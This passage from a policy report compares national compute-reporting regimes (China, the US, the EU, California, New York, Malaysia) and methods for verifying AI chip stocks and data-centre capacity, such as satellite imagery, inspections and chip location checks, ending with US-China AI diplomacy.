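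But the hourly figures could hint at the kind of work a customer is doing. The invented customer in the manual's sample data uses 48% of its GPU capacity at five in the morning and 95% at ten, which would suit a service for office workers. A customer that kept thousands of chips above 90% day and night for two months would look more like a developer training a model. Batch work could look much the same, so this pattern would be a reason to ask questions but would not prove that the customer was training a model.

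Operators submit the reports themselves. Xiamen's platform encrypts each report and checks its digital signature, which helps to show who sent it and that nobody altered it on the way. A centre could still sign a report about cards it doesn't have. The manual covers only Xiamen's platform, and no published document shows that all cities collect this much.

Some physical checks exist, but they concern energy. Shanghai's 2026 inspection programme covers computing facilities with 800 or more standard racks, or about 2 megawatts, and the 2025 programme combined paperwork with site visits. The inspectors' task is to find out whether a centre wastes electricity, though an inspector who compared its power use with its declared chips might notice a large discrepancy.

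### Efficient use, not oversight of models

MIIT gives economic reasons for this monitoring. Its explanation of the interconnection plan is about matching supply with demand and getting more use out of public computing. The January 2026 notice likewise says the results should help regions and companies adjust what they build. Where the plans mention safety, they mostly refer to keeping the service running and protecting it from attacks, with backup systems and emergency drills.

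The items listed in the census notice do not include which model a company is training, how many operations it has used or what the model can do. Xiamen's contract codes come closest to recording this information, but a broad label such as "model training" would apply to both a hospital's small diagnostic model and a rival to GPT-5.

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow interim measures from China's internet regulator. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. The measures have no compute threshold and don't apply to models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so a very large training run could finish before these rules required anyone to report it.

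The hardware reporting system could still help officials oversee models. Once thousands of data centres report daily through a common interface, officials can add a question about training runs far more easily than a government starting from nothing could. The public documents so far show that officials could do this, but not that they have decided to.

### The American order and its successors

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 combined both kinds of register. Developers had to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected the weights and how the models performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23.

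Anyone who acquired or held a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total power. The threshold was a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre with fast internal connections:

**10^20 ÷ (0.99 × 10^15) ≈ 101,000 H100s**

That figure is for 16-bit arithmetic. The order didn't specify a number format, and in 8-bit arithmetic about 50,000 H100s would have reached the threshold. In either format, a cluster at the threshold would have drawn hundreds of times the 250 kilowatts at which a Chinese centre has to register.

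BIS proposed detailed rules for quarterly reports in September 2024 but hadn't finished them when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation left no general federal requirement to report large clusters or training runs.

California has since taken up part of the task. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which matters now that so much compute goes into post-training. These developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks they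 find when they use their models internally.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two thresholds. It requires developers to publish a safety framework and to report any serious incident within 72 hours.

Neither state keeps a register of chips. A developer determines for itself whether it has passed 10^26 operations, and it doesn't have to disclose in its public report where the computing took place. California enforces its rules with fines and protects employees who report a serious danger. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowers are likely to be effective because they can expose many kinds of violation, including some that no technical measurement would reveal.

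### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will, so the notice can be due before training ends. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It may argue that the presumption is wrong for its model.

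The Commission's guidelines let developers estimate training compute either from their chips and running time or from the model's size and the number of training tokens. The estimate should be accurate to within about 30%. With that margin, a developer that calculates 9 × 10^25 operations is well over the 10^25 threshold, while the true figure for one that calculates 9 × 10^24 could fall on either side of it.

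Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, running its own evaluations of models and imposing fines. But they apply only to models that companies place on the EU market, so a Chinese developer that trains a model in Inner Mongolia and sells it only in China does not have to report anything to the Commission.

The EU also collects data from data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, under energy-efficiency rules that cover things like electricity, water and waste heat. As in Shanghai, the officials who know most about the data centres are not looking for AI models.

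### Malaysia's count of imports

Malaysia matters because Chinese companies rent so many chips there. In November 2026 its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). The announcement came days before the new American export rule, which makes suppliers and data centres check who ultimately owns their customers.

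Import figures would give Malaysia a running total of the chips entering the country. Since July 2025 it has also required a permit for exports of high-performance American AI chips, with 30 days' notice. Together, the two measures allow a simple check:

**chips that should be in Malaysia = declared imports − permitted exports**

If a data centre declared 10,000 chips and had no permit to export any, an inspector should be able to find all 10,000. Power use provides a rough check from a distance, because 10,000 H100s in eight-chip servers draw nearly 13 megawatts at full load. If the centre drew only 3 megawatts, there might be an innocent explanation, such as a shortage of customers, but the gap would justify an inspection.

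This would help with questions like the one raised by the Megaspeed case, where Nvidia couldn't locate about 50,000 chips. It would do little to show who was using the remaining chips or what for. The reported announcement gives no threshold, reporting interval or penalty.

### The systems side by side

| System | Who reports | What they report | Threshold | How officials check | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
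| **China** | Data-centre and cloud companies | Sites, chips, capacity, racks in use | 100 standard racks (250 kW) for the register | Data-quality checks, some energy inspections | What the chips are training, small server rooms, chips rented abroad |
| **US order, 2023–25** | Developers and cluster owners | Large models, their tests and security, large clusters | 10^26 operations, or 10^20 per second for a cluster | Mainly self-reporting | Everything below these very high thresholds |
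| **California and New York** | Developers | Safety frameworks, incidents | 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million revenue | Fines, and whistleblowers in California | Where the chips are and how many |
| **EU** | Developers | Models above the threshold, their risks and incidents | 10^25 operations | Document requests, evaluations, fines | Models that nobody offers in the EU |
| **Malaysia (announced)** | Data centres | Chip imports, power use | Not announced | Not announced | Probably the customers and their models |

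### One training run at three cloud companies

Imagine that a developer rents 40,000 H100s from each of three cloud companies and trains a single model on all 120,000. At 40% utilisation, 29 days of work comes to about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, with each company hosting a third. Fast links between the sites, or a method that synchronises rarely, would make such a split possible. What officials learn depends on the law and on whether the developer is honest:

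| System | Developer reports honestly | Developer stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| China's hardware register | Three sites with 40,000 chips each | The same |
| Xiamen's daily reports, if all three cities had them | One customer using 120,000 chips | The same, unless it rents under several names |
| US order of 2023 | One run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations | Nothing about the run or its use of the three sites |
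| California and New York | A developer above the threshold | Nothing, unless someone talks |
| EU | One model far above the threshold, if it is for the EU market | Nothing until the model attracts attention |
| Malaysia, if the sites were there | Imports and about 50 MW of server power at each site | The same |

The 2023 order's cluster rule would not have covered the three sites if they had only the rented chips. A site with 40,000 H100s has a peak speed of about 4 × 10^19 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 8 × 10^19 in 8-bit, both below the threshold.

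Requiring cloud companies to report large training runs wouldn't solve the problem by itself. If the threshold were 10^26 operations and each company saw only 4 × 10^25, none would have anything to report. Someone has to add up each customer's use across all the companies, which requires a common way to identify the customer. Xiamen uses official company numbers, which would work as long as the developer didn't rent through subsidiaries. A register of ultimate owners would help in that case.

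Officials would also need to know whether the three jobs belonged to the same model. A customer could instead be training three separate models with 4 × 10^25 operations each, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's. Both cases would use the same total number of chip-hours, so officials could tell them apart only through the developer's records, the traffic between the sites or an insider.

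### Secrecy and surveillance

Companies have good reason to worry about detailed reporting, because hourly data could show a rival when a developer began a large training run and roughly how big it was. Shanghai's census notice forbids companies to leak or sell the data and says violators will be investigated. European law requires officials to protect trade secrets. These rules reduce the risk, but a central database is still an attractive target for spies.

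A Chinese database of computing capacity would be unusually sensitive because a leak could help American investigators trace smuggled chips. Operators therefore have a reason to omit those chips or misstate their brand, while local officials with capacity targets have a reason to overstate capacity. Without inspections, Beijing can't assume that these errors cancel out.

A register of training runs requires less information than an hourly record of every chip. The EU needs only an estimate of total operations and documents about the model. This makes a register less intrusive but easier to evade.

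The surveillance objection is more serious for customers than for data centres. In Xiamen the city receives the name and hourly activity of every business that rents from a reporting centre, even one fine-tuning a small model on a few chips. Officials who already have wide powers over companies would learn early what those companies were working on.

A government interested only in very large models could collect much less data. It could, for example, ask for the names only of customers using more than 1,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a customer just below that limit would need about 290 days to do 10^25 operations. Most start-ups would stay out of the records, although a developer could split its work among several accounts. China's platforms also use customer data to match supply with demand, so their operators would probably resist such a limit even if regulators didn't need the other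 data.

### When better methods overtake the threshold

Better algorithms also weaken reporting thresholds. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a model that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 5 × 10^23 three years later. Even at the slower estimate of 2.5-fold a year, it would take 6 × 10^24, which is below both the EU's and California's thresholds.

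The same problem appears in Epoch AI's estimates for real models, which put GPT-4 above the EU's threshold and Moonshot's much more capable Kimi K2 Thinking below it. They also put GPT-5 below 10^26, though the estimates for the newest models are speculative. OpenAI could still come under California's law because of another model.

This matters less if the law only has to identify the leading developers, whose largest runs keep growing. Legislators have also allowed for changes. The European Commission can amend the threshold and designate a model below it as a systemic risk, and a California agency must review that state's definitions every year from 2027. But a lower threshold would cover more small developers, who have less money for paperwork and often pose less risk. Post-training is another difficulty, because it can greatly improve a model using compute that an older definition might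 not count.

Hardware registers stay useful longer in one respect, because a count of chips doesn't depend on how well anyone uses them. But the size above which a site must register can still become too high. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, so a government facing a determined evader might have to monitor fairly small data centres. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6.4 megawatts for its servers. Such a site is about 25 times the size at which China already requires a computing centre to register, but only a twentieth of the old American cluster threshold in 16-bit arithmetic.

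## Checking another country's computing capacity from outside

A government can order its own data centres to fill in a form. It has no such power over another country's, so it has to collect evidence from a distance or negotiate access. Verification means using such evidence, instead of trust, to check that a state or company does what it has declared or agreed. Some methods need no help from the country being checked, and others can't work without it:

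| Method | What it shows | Readiness | Who must cooperate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Satellite images** | Buildings, cooling equipment, signs of activity | In use | Nobody in the country | Can't see the chips or find every site |
| **Power and cooling data** | Roughly how much a site can run | In use for rough estimates | Grid operators, for meter readings | Doesn't show the type of chip or its task |
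| **Production and sales records** | How many chips exist, by maker | In use | Chipmakers and customs offices | Loses track of chips after the sale |
| **Declared inventories with inspection** | Chips at each declared site | Could start at once | The country under inspection | Undeclared sites |
| **Location function in a chip** | Roughly where the chip is | In use on some Nvidia chips, less secure than a treaty would need | Chipmakers and chip owners | Covers only chips that have it |
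| **Metering function in a chip** | How many operations the chip has done | Years of research away | Chipmakers, owners and both governments | No working prototype |

### Reading a data centre from above

Analysts studying satellite images learn most from the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a site whose machines use more power needs more cooling. Epoch AI's researchers measure chillers and cooling towers in the images, work out how much power they can handle, and compare the result with permits and company statements, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A site's total power is typically about 1.3 times the power of its computing equipment.

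Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is the best-documented Chinese example. The cooling on four of its buildings can handle about 286 megawatts, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Dividing by 1.3 gives about 220 megawatts of computing equipment, close to the 216 that Epoch AI expects when the fourth building opens. The site's electrical substation can supply 304 megawatts and its backup generators 230, which suggest similar totals.

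Images can also show whether a building is running. Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so a turning fan leaves coloured smears. In March 2026 Epoch AI saw water vapour above one Horinger building but none above another, where a crane was still standing. By May the second building's fans were turning and cars were parked in front. A third building was running by August, which raised the estimate for the site from 41,000 to 81,000 H100e in three months.

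The images don't show which chips are inside. Epoch AI inferred about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, mainly from Huawei's sales and the usual delay before a buyer installs its chips. The same 170 megawatts could run about 120,000 Nvidia H100s, at 1.4 kilowatts each. Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's, so with them the same power could provide roughly 200,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI also assumed that 76% of the racks were occupied, a reported figure for the whole Horinger district. If all the racks were full, its method would give about 107,000 H100 equivalents.

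Companies sometimes exaggerate their computing capacity, and imagery is good at revealing this. Elon Musk announced that xAI's Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee had reached 1 gigawatt, but Epoch AI's images showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends imagery as one tool for independent verification and tests it on xAI's first Colossus site and a data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

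Both of those sites were already well known. Finding an unannounced site is harder, because analysts first have to know where to look. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says its researchers find data centres through company announcements, news reports, databases and social media, as well as images. A government has better satellites and more analysts, but it faces the same problem in a country with thousands of licensed computing centres.

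Very large projects are hard to miss. Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً* reports on an investigation by Al Jazeera's open-source unit into Envision's campus in Ulanqab. In July 2025 the site was farmland and a small village. About 15 months later the company handed over a first phase of around 200 megawatts. At Horinger's 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, that could power about 95,000 H100e if all of it went to computing equipment. But images of the site would look much the same if most of the racks did not have chips yet.

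### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather count chips where companies make and sell them than search for secret data centres. Only a few companies make advanced chips, and an inspector who looks only for one huge building could miss a large training run spread across several sites.

Much of the evidence on American chips is public. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* draws on earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' research. Customs records give a rough idea of which countries the chips went to. The evidence is much weaker on what happens to the chips after the first buyer receives them.

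This is why the estimates for China are so wide. ChinaTalk's range for chips that China bought legally from abroad spans only 175,000 H100e, while its ranges for smuggled chips and for chips rented abroad each span more than a million. ChinaTalk thinks that making cloud companies identify their customers would narrow the range for rented chips, and the American remote-access rule of November 2026 goes some way towards that.

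### Why a national total can't confirm a limit

Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would operate a cluster of 100,000 H100e or more. An American analyst with only ChinaTalk's supply estimate, 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e, would have no hope of confirming that China was complying:

**(4.8 million − 1.8 million) ÷ 100,000 = 30 clusters**

The gap between the ends of the range is large enough for 30 forbidden clusters. Even the narrower range of 2.2 to 3.9 million, which treats the errors as independent, is wide enough for 17. If chips rented abroad are left out, the low and high estimates for chips inside China add up to about 1.1 and 3 million, which is still a difference of 19 clusters.

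To detect one extra cluster this way, an analyst would have had to know China's domestic stock at the end of 2025 to within about 5%. The task gets harder as the stock grows. If China reaches its 2030 target of about 9.9 million H100e, one cluster will be 1% of the total.

Even a perfect total wouldn't be enough, because a limit on cluster size concerns how the chips are arranged. Two million H100e could be in 20 clusters of 100,000 or 2,000 clusters of 1,000. The analyst has to look at individual sites, where power use helps a great deal:

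**100,000 chips × 1.4 kW = 140 MW**

The 1.4-kilowatt figure covers an H100 and its share of the server and network. With cooling and other overheads, the H100 site would need about 180 megawatts. A cluster of Huawei chips with the same total speed would need about 210 megawatts for its computing equipment and 270 megawatts in all. Either site would be about as conspicuous as Horinger, so satellite images could probably reveal it if analysts knew roughly where to look.

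Electricity data could help outside observers choose where to look, but only at a local level. Data services in Ulanqab drew an average of about 920 megawatts in the first half of 2026. A new 180-megawatt site would add about 20% to that, but their demand had grown by around 420 megawatts in a year, so an increase of that size could easily be ordinary growth. Readings from individual substations would be much more useful, but the operators who hold them answer to the Chinese state.

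High power use doesn't prove that a site is training a model. Ansari points out that climate simulations and other scientific work can look like training, and that no published study has measured how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. In one test where the operators were not trying to mislead anyone, software that also used data from inside the servers identified AI training with 95% accuracy.

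### Sending inspectors

Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately if the governments agreed to them. Each country would declare its data centres and chips. Inspectors would then visit, count the chips and install cameras to check that none left the building. The method needs no new technology, but governments would have to let foreigners into some of their most valuable facilities.

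Inspectors wouldn't have to visit every site. If a country declared 200 data centres and gave false figures for ten of them, inspectors who chose 20 at random would have about a 66% chance of visiting at least one of the ten. With 40 visits, the chance would rise to 90%. These odds are useful only if inspectors notice a false figure when they visit, and they apply only to declared sites, so governments would still need satellites and chip records to look for undeclared ones.

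Counting chips also doesn't show what they are used for. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work, but only in a data centre that both sides trust, and building one would be hard. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about limiting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, a group of 128 chips with fast internal links and a very slow link to the outside could answer users' questions but couldn't easily join a large training run.

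The difference in data is enormous. At the rate used earlier in this report for ChinaTalk's estimate of demand, 128 H100s produce about 28,000 tokens a second. At 4 bytes per token, they need less than 1 megabit per second to send their answers. On a link with ten times that capacity, one full exchange of updates for a trillion-parameter model would take:

**1.6 × 10^13 bits ÷ 10^7 bits per second = 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days**

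The same exchange takes 40 seconds on a 400 Gbit/s link. Training methods that exchange less data make the limit less effective, so inspectors would have to revise it as those methods improved. The limit would also hinder legitimate services that send a lot of data, such as video generation.

### Asking a chip where it is

A chip can help to prove its location by answering a signal from a server whose position is known. The signal can't outrun light in optical fibre, so the response time sets a maximum distance:

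**maximum distance = 200 km per ms × response time ÷ 2**

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is no more than 200 kilometres away. It could be in Johor, just across the border, but not in Inner Mongolia, from which a reply would take more than 40 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network can also delay it.

The chip signs its answer with a secret key so that the server can verify which chip replied. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting that key the main security problem, since anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Existing chips may be secure enough to hinder smugglers, but a treaty would need protection against a government's best engineers.

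The US Congress is considering whether to require such checks on exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require, within a year of the bill becoming law, a way to tell whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the draft's options as inspections, company statements and location signals. In mid-November, the Act was one of three chip-security bills that the Senate might add to the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December.

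In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September that signals may also be the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviews one of the CSET researchers about what location checks can and can't do for export controls.

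If the Commerce Department chose inspections instead, they might not be random or at short notice. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March calls only for "periodic" audits. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, because the odds in the 200-site example depend on inspectors choosing the sites without warning.

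The bill would let officials locate a chip but not switch it off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require an advanced chip to verify that it has a licence before connecting.

At the start of December, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software verifies a chip's identity and location for audits by BIS, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. It covers more than 100,000 chips so far, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is about 2% of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026 alone. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, but hasn't said what happens to a customer that refuses.

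### Metering the work a chip does

A location check can't show whether a chip is training a forbidden model, so some researchers want chips to keep a tamper-resistant count of their operations. An H100 already counts operations, but engineers designed its counters to find faults, so Ansari considers them the weakest choice against someone determined to cheat.

Ansari describes two stronger designs. One spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each allowing a limited amount of work before it needs a new authorisation. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. The other design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip, where it checks all the data going in and out. This design is easier to protect, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

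Neither design is nearly ready for use in a treaty. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years for the chips to become common. If work began at the end of 2026, the chips would be common in mid-2032 at the earliest, after China's current five-year plan ends. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about one kind of secure add-on for existing chips, which they thought engineers could probably design and test in less than two years.

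Ansari argues that inspectors only need to be able to see afterwards that someone has tampered with the hardware, so it doesn't have to be tamper-proof. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, uses the same standard for its seals. This makes the engineering more realistic, but inspectors must be able to reach the chips.

### Proposals for a treaty

Most proposals from 2025 and 2026 combine these methods. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a global chip registry, records of every change of ownership, identity checks on customers and audits of data centres to enforce a worldwide pause on training above a set number of operations. They compare this to taxation, in which a government writes the rules, collects most of the tax automatically and audits what people report.

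Ansari reviews several other plans, including one for an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA and another for a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. His main criticism is that the tools a treaty needs most, such as metering and proof of what a chip has trained, are the least developed. Existing tools, such as cloud companies' billing records, work best when a government checks companies in its own territory.

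A first agreement would therefore have to rely mostly on declarations and visits. It could cover the number of chips at large sites long before anyone could reliably measure what each chip had done.

### What China's programme makes easier and harder

China could probably prepare a declaration faster than most countries. It has already asked its data centres how many chips they have and how many are domestic, and its monitoring platform covers most of its official AI capacity. State telecoms companies run many of the centres, and the eight computing hubs hold nearly 90% of the total. At the end of 2025 China counted 42 clusters of 10,000 chips or more, few enough for inspectors to visit every one.

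The official data would still need a lot of work before a treaty could rely on it. The two official totals for June 2026 differ by the equivalent of two clusters of 100,000 H100e each. A treaty would require one agreed method of counting and a list of the sites included in the total.

State control also removes some independent checks. In the United States, an outsider can compare a company's claims with its financial accounts, local building permits, court records and what its competitors say. In China, the state owns or supervises the telecoms companies, the grid operators and the officials who collect the figures. If the state decided to conceal a site, the institutions that drew up the declaration could also leave the site out of other records. Foreign inspectors and satellites would then be the main sources that the state didn't control.

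Chinese-made chips are also hard to count from outside. Nvidia's accounts don't cover Huawei's production, and an American law requiring location functions in exported chips wouldn't apply to chips that Huawei designs and sells in China. At the end of 2025, most of the uncertainty about China's stock came from smuggled and rented chips, almost all of them foreign, but that may change if the domestic stock grows. The width of ChinaTalk's range for Chinese-made chips is about 60% of its central estimate. If China had 8 million H100e of domestic chips in 2030, a range of the same proportion would be 4.8 million H100e wide, enough for 48 clusters of 100,000 H100e each.

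Inspectors at Chinese factories could reduce this uncertainty, but counting silicon wafers wouldn't be enough. If SMIC used 20,000 wafers a month for the 910C, it would get enough working dies for about 480,000 chips a year at a 5% yield and 1.9 million at 20%. IFP cites reports of yields across that range. Inspectors could get a much better count at the packaging plants, where workers assemble the finished chips.

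Such access would be very sensitive, because it would let the United States see exactly how well its export controls were working. The controls limit the number of chips in China today, but they also make verification harder in the long run by encouraging the country to build a supply chain that outsiders can't easily see into.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk about AI risks but not to count chips. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except for the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese State Council calls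 it the AI Dialogue. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but didn't adopt it.

Even the incident channel needs a lot of preparation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo says both countries would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which were serious enough to tell the other side about and assign technical staff to the work. Kyle Chan expects them to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

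The dialogue does not require either country to reveal how much computing capacity it has, but it could help with verification later, since technical staff who had already handled incident reports together would find it easier to discuss inspections. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations sees the dialogue as a way to build confidence but thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, the United States is ahead in AI and China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept limits.

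The next exchange was due by November, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that, in Bessent's account, AI shouldn't be autonomous in "major military actions". Xinhua's more general account says Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

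Counting chips would not help check the military pledge. A weapon that waits for an officer's approval can use the same chips as one that doesn't, and the software that controls whether it waits may run on a single machine. Inspectors would need access to military software and procedures, which is much harder to negotiate than a visit to a civilian data centre.

The leaders also disagree in public about international rules. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). In July Xi had called for AI to be a "symphony of international cooperation" and offered to help developing countries build their own capabilities. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)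 contrasts the two countries' approaches. But Xi's statements don't commit China to letting foreign inspectors into its data centres, and Trump's objection to global rules doesn't rule out a bilateral deal.

Bessent said after the meeting that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two sides could make progress much more easily on farm trade than on AI or chip controls. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
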